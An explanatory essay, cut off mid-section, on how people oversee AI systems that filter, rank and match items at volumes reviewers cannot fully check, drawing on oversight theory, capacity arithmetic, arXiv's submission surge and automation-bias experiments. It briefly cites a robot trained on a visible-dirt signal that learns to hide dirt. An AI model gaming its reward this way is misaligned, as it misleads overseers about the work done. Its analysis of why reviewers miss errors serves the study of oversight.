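# Human oversight of AI filtering, ranking and matching at volumes people cannot check

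## What does it mean to oversee a filter, a ranking or a match?

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises the system and has some authority to change what it does or undo the effects. Organisations add it as a safeguard to catch mistakes when software sorts job applications, insurance claims, scientific papers or security alerts. This is easy to picture when the software gives ten verdicts a day, but when it gives thousands, nobody can look at more than a small share of them, and it is no longer obvious what the person is overseeing.

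A hypothetical employer receives 50,000 job applications a month and uses an AI system to sort them. The system first acts as a filter, which decides which items go forward, by dropping applications that seem to miss a requirement. It then scores the remaining applications and puts them in order. This ranking determines which applications people see first, or at all. The system also matches some applicants with vacancies they did not apply for. Matching means pairing items or people with each other, as a police system does when it links a face on video to a record. The recruiters open the top 400 applications. They are the reviewers, whose job is to approve, correct or reject what the system produced.

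At this volume, there is little difference between a filter and a ranking. For the applicant, being ranked 3,000th has the same result as being rejected, because nobody will open the application.

### Errors people see and errors they don't

Here, an application is good if a recruiter who read it carefully would want to interview the applicant. The system can go wrong by forwarding a poor application (a wrong acceptance) or dropping a good one (a wrongful rejection).

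For example, a vacancy receives 100 applications, 10 of them good. The system forwards 8, and 6 of those are good. Precision is the share of forwarded items that are good, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of all good items that the system forwarded, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Recruiters will discover the 2 wrong acceptances because they read the forwarded applications, but nobody reads the rejected ones, which include the other 4 good applications.

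Now suppose that over the whole month, 1,000 of the 50,000 applications are good and 300 of those are among the 400 that recruiters see. Precision is 75% again, but recall falls to 30%. The two situations look identical to recruiters, because three in four of the applications they open are worth opening. Overall accuracy would not reveal the difference either, because the system classifies 49,200 of the 50,000 applications correctly, or 98.4%, while missing 700 of the 1,000 good ones. Most of that loss comes from having only 400 places, since even a perfect ranking would leave out 600 good applicants.

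### Where the person stands

An employer worried about these errors can have a person oversee the system at several points. A recruiter can approve every verdict before it affects the applicant, which makes the recruiter's judgement the final check. A supervisor can watch the whole stream of verdicts, for example on a screen showing pass rates for each job, and pause the system when something looks wrong. A manager can write the rules in advance (what counts as a requirement, how many applications go forward) and audit the results after the letters have gone out.

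These jobs protect applicants to very different degrees. Someone who approves each item can rescue an individual applicant. Someone watching pass rates can notice that a whole group has stopped getting through, but won't be able to detect a single wrongful rejection. The auditor can take time over individual cases, but too late to help that month's applicants unless the employer reopens their files. Real arrangements usually combine these jobs, which can hide a gap in oversight. The recruiters in the invented example approve 400 applications item by item but, unless somebody gives them another task, oversee none of the other 49,600.

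### What an overseer needs

Having a person in one of these places does not by itself make oversight effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and proposes four conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a person to do that reliably.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning that their actions can change the outcome. An observer lacks it, and so does a person with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. How much power is enough depends on the setting. For a tool that recommends university applicants to an admissions committee, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and pass the problem on to the supplier.

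The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and tell which action would reduce it. This knowledge can be incomplete as long as it is sufficient for that purpose. Self-control, as Sterz and colleagues define it, means that the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep takes it away, and so does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions mean that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly lacks fitting intentions, even if they have ample power, knowledge and self-control.

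On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for being morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If an organisation withholds the information or power that a reviewer needs, the reviewer is therefore neither effective nor to blame for the result.

The invented recruiters do reasonably well on all of this for the 400 applications in front of them. They may well have causal power over the rest, since the database holds every application and they could call up any of them, but they don't know which ones to call up. They therefore have real oversight of wrong acceptances but only nominal oversight of wrongful rejections, meaning that a person signs off but has no real chance of finding an error.

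Time pressure also makes oversight harder. Sterz and colleagues note that a person who has only a few seconds per warning may not know enough to respond, and in extreme cases may not have time to press the button. They list preselection as one thing that helps. In hiring, a tool could set aside the applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, which would leave the reviewer considerably fewer cases and should improve the attention each one gets. But the tool is itself a filter, and someone has to oversee it too, because the reviewer won't see the applicants it sets aside by mistake.

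The account is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues did not test it on working reviewers. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much a given context requires. For now, the conditions seem more useful for showing that an arrangement fails than for certifying that one works. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, applies them to the design of the overseer's job. It plausibly connects self-control with stimulating tasks and autonomy. Its link to causal power is weaker because it depends on overseers finding their contribution meaningful, and they might do so even if their stop button did not work.

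### Twelve assumptions about the person in charge

Regulators have begun to use this vocabulary. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, adopts the four conditions in its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), but replaces Sterz and colleagues' self-control with agency, the ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency overlaps a good deal with causal power, and the change shifts the emphasis from the reviewer's alertness to the reviewer's standing in the organisation. This suits the report's purpose of setting out what employers and suppliers owe the reviewer: time, training, a usable interface, and no fear of consequences for overriding.

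The report calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and does not merely complete a procedure, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Both definitions turn on results. An employer could not meet them by pointing to a job description; it would need some evidence of what its reviewers change. (The law has its own tests of meaningful involvement, and the report expressly offers no legal interpretation.)

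Much of the document examines twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers unsafe. Two concern the technology. One is that a system will only encounter the conditions its designers planned for, and the other is that it will hand unusual cases over to a person. The second is more dangerous for a hiring filter, because unless somebody has designed the filter to refer a strong applicant with an odd career to a person, it may just give the application a low score.

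Seven more concern the way people and systems work together. They are the beliefs that:

- automation leaves human judgement unaffected;
- a decision is not automated as long as a person supervises it;
- the person has the authority to decide;
- a person and a machine together do better;
- the person has workable means to override;
- explanations of the system's output improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a poor system.

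The remaining three are about the people themselves: that they know what to do, can do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

The belief that a decision is human because a person supervises it matters most when that supervision is nominal. People show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, the process is in effect automated, regardless of who signs off. It recommends that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it ran on its own.

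In several of the report's cases, people had formal authority over a system's output but little time, guidance or incentive to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers could formally overrule the classification, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS lists Robodebt under intentions, but it could almost as well be listed under time, because a target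 for the number of notices issued also limits how long staff can spend on each case.

These cases are illustrations, and the evidence behind them is uneven. For the failure of Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, the report cites a blog post. The cases give good reason to think that each assumption can fail, but little evidence of how often it does.

### Bainbridge's argument

On the belief that people can do the monitoring, the EDPS relies on an argument that the psychologist Bainbridge made four decades earlier about process plants and aircraft, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

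People are bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to Mackworth in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't ensure that they will, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

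Operators also struggle to take over from an automated system, because skill decays without use and knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through practice and feedback. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Something has usually gone wrong when operators must step in, so they need more skill than average at that moment. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

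She considered another irony more serious. The organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check it. If rules fully specify the decision, the computer applies them faster and to more factors than a person can follow, so nobody can verify it in real time. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether the results seem acceptable. And if human judgement was inadequate for the decision, it is unclear why the operator should prevail when the two disagree. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". The solution she describes would require the computer to decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even when that is technically less efficient.

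The point about skill probably applies to the invented employer. A recruiter who reads only the top 400 applications gradually loses touch with what the ordinary pool looks like, and so has less basis for suspecting that something is missing. The half-hour limit applies less well, since reading applications is not like watching a dial that rarely moves. The impossibility argument applies only in part. Employers often buy such a system because it is cheap and fast, without believing that it judges applicants better than a recruiter would. In that case a recruiter can check any one of its verdicts, but not all of them.

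### Too much to check, or too hard to judge

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for both situations, and it began with the problem of volume. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for cases where the designer can evaluate a system's behaviour, for instance by asking a person, but can't practically do so often. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The true standard might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. That isn't feasible for every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal may learn to hide the dirt. The research problem was how to use a limited "oversight budget", for example by combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones and learning when the quick ones can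 stand in.

Later work put more emphasis on difficulty. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) credit the 2016 paper with the idea but describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. They tested this by giving people hard questions and an unreliable AI assistant to talk to. One of the two tasks was hard only because time was short. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. On both tasks, people using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than people working unaided. The study was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four participants on each.

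*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates the two difficulties. It classes mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable. It classes the other difficulty as fundamental, because people evaluate some hard tasks badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. A determined employer could hire enough recruiters to read every application. At five minutes each, 50,000 applications take about 4,200 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 26 recruiters. But hiring more recruiters would not settle a question that none of them can answer from an application, such as who will still be good at the job in five years.

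*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that even if people, with help, could determine whether any given action of a very powerful AI system is acceptable, doing this for every action would take too many resources. It argues that a limited amount of careful checking will probably keep behavior acceptable on average, but can miss rare failures that do significant harm. It proposes delegating most of the checking to an AI system that needs fewer resources, which can cover vastly more cases but will judge each one less accurately.

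## When does the volume outrun the people who check it?

Reading all 50,000 applications at the invented employer would take about 4,200 hours a month. Suppose the employer can spare 600. Whether people can review a stream of submissions properly depends on a condition that Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available in that period.

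The employer's 600 hours of review time allow 43 seconds per application. If applications triple and the hours stay the same, each one gets 14 seconds. Coverage is the share of the required review work that the available reviewers can do. It equals C / (V × L), where C is the available review time, V is the number of applications and L is the time a proper review takes. If L is five minutes, coverage starts at 14% and falls to 5% when applications triple.

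The recruiters can give 7,200 applications five minutes each and leave the others unread, or they can open every file for 43 seconds. There is some evidence that review gets worse when reviewers have less time per item. Naito cites a study by Frakes and Wasserman of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours allotted to each application. After such a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

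How strict the inequality is depends on the value chosen for L. An employer can satisfy it without changing anything by declaring 43 seconds to be a proper review, so most of the practical argument is about how long a proper review takes.

### Why the number of errors found can stay level

An organisation may not notice that it is overloaded, because reviewers may not find more mistakes as the volume grows. The number they find depends on how many items they have time to read.

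Let p be the probability that a verdict is wrong and d the probability that a reviewer catches a wrong one. Then reviewers catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). Suppose 2% of the hiring system's verdicts are wrong, and the recruiters read 7,200 randomly chosen applications and spot 80% of the errors in them.

| Applications | Share of verdicts wrong | Wrong verdicts | Caught | Missed |
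|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 115 | 885 |
| 150,000 | 2% | 3,000 | 115 | 2,885 |
| 150,000 | 1% | 1,500 | 58 | 1,442 |

When applications triple, the recruiters still catch 115 errors, but the number they miss more than triples. The last row is in a way worse. The supplier has halved the error rate, so the recruiters find half as many errors as before, which looks like an improvement, but they miss over 60% more than they did at the start.

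Real recruiters wouldn't pick at random, and they will do better than this if they have a good sense of where the system goes wrong. But the example also leaves out the decline of attention over a long session.

### What growth does to extra reviewers

The obvious response is to hire. Naito's main result concerns how much time that buys when the load (V × L) grows by a fixed percentage each year. If an institution starts with s times the capacity it needs, its capacity stays flat and the load grows at a rate g, the load catches up after

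t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years.

If volume grows 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the load by 95%, equivalent to multiplying capacity by twenty, postpones it by 11.4 years. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of capacity, every doubling adds the same 2.6 years, whether the employer goes from four recruiters to eight or from 400 to 800.

The invented employer would get less than 11.4 years out of a 95% cut because it starts out overloaded. If a tool could safely set aside 95% of the applications, the rest would need about 208 hours of reading. At 30% growth they would fill the 600 hours again in about four years. (This also assumes that nobody has to check what the tool set aside.)

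Hiring a fixed number of extra reviewers every year helps little, because compound growth in volume eventually overtakes it. Slowing the growth helps more. An institution with twice the reviewing capacity it needs will run out of spare capacity in 2.6 years if volume grows 30% a year, and in about five years if it grows 15%.

All of this is theory. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity and the mathematics elementary, and he uses 30% as an illustration. He also restricts the argument to settings where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical test can establish correctness, a person or organisation answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit. Patent offices and peer review fit this description, but a hospital that uses AI to help diagnose its own patients does not, because its number of patients limits the volume.

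Two premises seem especially open to challenge: that growth continues at a compound rate, and that capacity means human capacity. If AI checkers count, capacity could grow as fast as the load, and the result no longer follows. Naito answers that when a person is accountable, somebody must also verify the AI checker, which brings back the human limit. That is reasonable if the effort of verifying the checker grows in proportion to the number of items, but much less persuasive if it doesn't.

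He also doubts that more accurate AI will relieve reviewers. Part of L is working out what kind of claim a passage makes (a measurement, an inference, an opinion) and so what standard to hold it to. Another part is acting on the verdict, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. Greater accuracy shortens neither task. It is unknown whether L is rising, and he has no direct evidence that it is.

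### Surges in submissions

The evidence that V is rising is much better. Researchers post papers on arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, written for arXiv, Boboris (2026) reports 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Submissions grew roughly 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. At the recent pace, doubling the number of moderators would offset about two years of growth.

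The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Growth has been fastest in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, where submissions rose more than sixfold in two years, according to The Insider (2026). In the same article, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. According to IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), he also said that good papers wait days or weeks as a result.

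It is less clear whether growth of 40% a year will last. Naito cites research on more than two million preprints, which found that researchers who started using large language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. He notes that these are one-time increases. Part of the surge may therefore level off once most researchers use the tools, although better tools could cause another increase.

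Other institutions have had surges too. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November figure. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting, but that is an inference, and a single month is weak evidence.

At AI conferences, the strain shows in both the reviews and the papers. Naito reports an estimate that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. About one in twenty papers that NeurIPS and USENIX Security accepted in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. This shows that obvious errors get past expert reviewers, but not that overload is the reason, since a reviewer with plenty of time may also skip the reference list.

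### A company where output doubled

If review simply got worse as volume rose, a company that suddenly produced far more work should see more of it go wrong. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one such company, a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The firm measured output by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

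The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The pull requests also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The whole increase can't be attributed to AI tools, because developers chose when to start using them and other things changed at the company in the same months. The researchers' more conservative estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

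Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of people acting as reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. Review changed in several ways:

- The share of pull requests that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%.
- The share on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

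The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Human attention per reviewer stayed about level but covered a smaller part of a much larger total. If the shares and the volume are measured from roughly the same starting point, the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold.

Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

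This is evidence against the idea that quality must drop as soon as human coverage does. The measures are coarse, though. A stable merge rate means little once approval has become easier. The share of changes that are undone can stay flat while their number rises, because the total is growing. None of the measures captures security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but that they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

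Mistakes in code may also be unusually easy to catch. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that programs can verify software automatically and that errors in it surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. No error message appears when a job applicant is wrongly rejected, so the result at the software company doesn't carry over easily to the invented employer.

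Studies of open-source software seem to conflict. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which covers several ways of dividing work between a person and an AI, found that people close most jointly written pull requests without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports fewer human comments per line of code in AI projects. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it examined drew more comments on average than those from people.

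These findings are compatible. At the software company, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes from the same author in the same month, while the share of all changes with a human comment nearly halved. Comparing AI work with human work from the same period will not show a decline that affects both.

### Review in seconds

Two journalistic investigations describe what an extreme case might look like. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that the health insurer Cigna used a system that compared the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files, spending seconds or less on each claim.

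Cigna disputed the account. It said the system was simple sorting software that sped up payment for routine tests, and that nobody was refused care, since the review took place after treatment. Policyholders sued the company in California later that year.

In 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an investigation of Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants, and that officers often spent only seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

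Both denials are partly about L. If a claim requires only comparing two billing codes, a doctor who spends a second on it is not overloaded, but it is then hard to explain what the doctor's signature adds. The army says the seconds that the officers described are not the whole review. Logs of how long people spent on each case and what they opened would settle much of this, but outsiders rarely see them.

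The stakes also affect whether missed errors come to light. An insurer can learn of a possible error when a patient appeals an unexpected bill, but a man whom an officer wrongly approved as a target cannot appeal. Even an honest count of the known errors would therefore be a poor measure of Lavender's accuracy.

Public reporting on automated decisions doesn't yet show how carefully people check them. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform that removes a post must tell the user whether it used automated means. That disclosure doesn't reveal whether a moderator read the post carefully or approved the software's suggestion in two seconds.

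### Limiting what comes in

If reviewers can't keep up with the volume of submissions, an institution can limit it. Naito proposes doing this without judging whether any submission is good. He argues that having an AI judge quality would introduce its mistakes at intake, while having a person do it would use up the time the limit was supposed to save.

His scheme first limits how many items each verified person may submit. The institution also caps the hours reviewers spend, for example at 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. Each submission then gets a score that estimates how much work it will cause, based on things software can count, such as the claims and pages in a patent application. The simplest version divides each count by the median for the field, raises any result below one to one, and multiplies the results. An application with twice the median number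 of both claims and pages scores four.

Submissions that score over the threshold require an extra step that takes up the submitter's time. Naito's example is a wait at an office that checks identity. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a score eight times the threshold means sixteen hours. Naito prefers time to money because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would exclude most other people. He doesn't recommend the waiting room as it stands, and offers it only to show that a scheme could meet all his requirements at once.

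The cap guarantees that reviewers are never overloaded, but people may still wait a long time for a decision. If demand keeps compounding, the backlog will grow without limit unless the institution accepts a smaller and smaller share of what arrives.

Naito also simulated the scheme with 100,000 combinations of assumed values. The median time to overload was five years with extra reviewers alone and eight years with the full scheme. The advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years, and he thinks that with current AI they might need only one or two. By year ten of the median run, half of the demand had to wait or go elsewhere even under the full scheme, against 82% with extra reviewers alone. By year twenty the figure was over 90% either way. Naito chose the ranges of values himself, so these results follow from his assumptions and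 don't show how well the scheme would work in a real patent office.

The simplest part of the proposal, a limit on submissions, is already in place at arXiv. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person at most two submissions a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators spend time on those too. But a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the rule by taking turns to upload.

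Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the total for October, the cap's first month, at 42,000 new papers, about 4% above September. This isn't a fair test of the cap, since nobody knows how many papers would have been submitted without it. But the rise suggests that the heaviest submitters account for less of the volume than one might hope, or that they found co-authors to upload for them.

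arXiv has narrowed the entrance in other ways:

- In computer science, it now accepts review articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere. The Decoder notes that ordinary research papers are unaffected.
- Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Previously an email address at a reputable institution was enough.
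- Papers in other languages need a full English translation. Growth in submissions was one trigger for this rule, according to Physics Today, along with the arrival of adequate free translation software.
- Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, though only on "incontrovertible evidence", as CERN Courier (2026) explains.

Unlike the other rules, the suspension rule applies only after somebody has found an invented reference, which takes time that checkers are already short of. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

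The other rules save moderators' time by placing burdens on submitters, and some submitters can bear them more easily than others. A doctoral student in a well-connected group will find an endorser in an afternoon, while a capable researcher outside that network may not find one at all, and moderators will never know what they missed. Waiting times have the same problem. Naito acknowledges that they would be hardest on people with disabilities, people far from an office and people in poor countries, while a company could pay staff to wait. He thinks a per-person cap is much harder to justify for the courts, where access is a right.

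His best reply is that overload limits access anyway. Reviewers who can't read everything fall back on signals such as the author's university, and outsiders then lose out with no published rule to object to. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer a stated limit to an unstated one, but it doesn't show that any particular limit is fair.

A per-person cap would probably do very little for the invented employer. Such a cap works when a few people submit a great deal, as Dietterich says happens at arXiv. A job applicant may use AI to apply to 200 employers, but each employer receives only one of those applications. A job platform could impose a cap across employers, but this would most hurt people who have been out of work for a long time and need to apply widely. The employer could instead close each vacancy after a fixed number of applications, which rewards whoever applies fastest,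 or choose at random which applications its recruiters read. A lottery at least doesn't favor people with connections or free time, though it discards good applicants at the same rate as poor ones.

The fairness problem is much smaller when the organisation itself generates the volume, because it can reduce the volume without turning away outsiders. The software company could merge fewer changes, and an army that cannot examine its proposed targets properly can approve fewer of them. Both would then work more slowly, and speed is usually why they adopted the system.

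## What do reviewers catch when they do look?

Reducing the volume gives reviewers more time for each item, but they can still miss errors. Suppose a recruiter spends five minutes on an application that the system has wrongly recommended, then approves it. The recruiter may have noticed weaknesses but followed the recommendation anyway, or may not have looked very hard because nearly every other recommendation that week was sound. The recruiter may have been tired if it was the sixtieth file of the day. Or the recruiter may no longer know what a strong application for that job looks like after two years of reading only what the system forwards.

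The employer's records would look the same in all four cases, but researchers can distinguish them by experiment. They can measure how far people follow a suggestion by comparing verdicts on similar items with and without it. They can test whether the rarity of errors matters by keeping an item the same and changing how many of the others contain errors. Tiredness should show up as a difference between the start and end of a session, and lost skill as worse work without the tool after months of using it. There is a good deal of evidence on suggestions and rare errors, but much less on tiredness and lost skill.

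### Choosing among equally good applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people in the United States to pick job applicants for interview. Each scenario had a job description and five résumés. Two came from White men and two from men of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), with names and club memberships signalling race. A separate panel rated these four about equally qualified. The fifth résumé was for a different occupation, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants had four minutes to choose three applicants.

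Anyone who chose three of the four suitable applicants had to favour one group by two to one, and the researchers measured how often White applicants were the majority. Participants did one scenario without AI, then three with simulated AI recommendations in random order. The recommendations were balanced in one scenario, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. The moderate bias used rates from tests of three real language models, or the reverse of those rates. In the severely biased scenario, the AI recommended both suitable applicants from one group and neither from the other.

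The analysis covered 528 participants and 1,526 scenarios. These are the estimated probabilities that participants chose a White majority for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner or construction manager:

| AI recommendations | White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White applicants | 75% |
| Moderately against them | 25% |
| Only White applicants | 90% |
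| No White applicants | 9% |

For low-status jobs such as usher or housekeeper, people chose White applicants 41% of the time without AI, 85% when the AI recommended only White applicants and 14% when it recommended none. People who chose roughly evenly on their own followed the AI's bias in either direction. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendation rates.

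A low opinion of the AI gave participants little protection from its influence. Even those who called the recommendations poor were about 45% less likely to choose a White majority for high-status jobs when the AI recommended no White applicants. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

Half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants, and the others took it afterwards. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person links two ideas, here race and social status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. People who took it first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs. This is a trend rather than an established effect, because the order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job but no single pairwise comparison was significant. The interaction also involves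 job status and not the AI's advice, so it is weak evidence that the test helps people resist a biased system.

The study shows that people let the AI decide when the files give them no reason to prefer one applicant over another. Whether this is automation bias in the strict sense is debatable, because the files held no contrary evidence to ignore. The applicants were equally good by design, so a participant who took the AI's advice still chose suitable people. No one could have recognised the bias from a single scenario either, since a fair system might also recommend two White men sometimes.

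That is common in hiring, because candidates for the last few interview places are often closely matched. Someone tracking pass rates over many vacancies could notice the problem, but reading each file more carefully would not reveal it.

Wilson and colleagues recruited members of the public online, most of whom had little experience of hiring. They discarded 345 of 2,300 scenarios, about one in seven, because the participant had failed an attention check by picking the man whose résumé was for another job. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the published results, which exclude those scenarios.

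### When the evidence contradicts the machine

Medical studies come closer to the strict definition, because the image or recording contains evidence that the suggestion is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly.

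Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers do better when they make up their own minds before seeing the machine's answer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before listening. The other half listened, gave a verdict, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

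The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% in the first to 60%, 50% and zero. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians overrode 58% of those recommendations and accepted 42%. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether they had noticed any changes, 18 said they had.

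Judging the sounds before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. The first group's unassisted verdicts stayed about equally accurate throughout, so these physicians had not lost the ability to classify the sounds, and tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the decline.

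The physicians who judged first became less sure of their own verdicts, and their confidence dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question themselves when they disagreed with the system.

The physicians had not been told that the accuracy figure they were given for the AI was out of date, so deferring to the AI was reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree, one of them must be right, and the odds are (0.96 × 0.25) to (0.04 × 0.75), or eight to one in favour of the AI. A physician who forms a view first can compare it with the recommendation, but the accuracy figure is a reason to abandon that view when they differ.

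Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. No block of the study met both standards. In the first block, the physicians and the AI together did worse than the AI alone, which was 90% accurate. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than the physicians did unassisted.

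The setting was artificial, since the physicians had little information about each patient and a real system would rarely get every case wrong. The AI always got worse and never recovered, so order effects are hard to rule out. A gradual or intermittent fault would probably be harder to notice than the one in the experiment, but physicians who used a system for months would also have more chances to learn how it normally performs.

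### Recruiters who can look elsewhere

Professional recruiters at work seem to follow AI less closely than the volunteers who read résumés online. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. (Kaya works at Jobindex.) For each vacancy, software proposed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could go through the list or skip it, and in both cases could search the database themselves. They contacted an average of about 23 people per vacancy.

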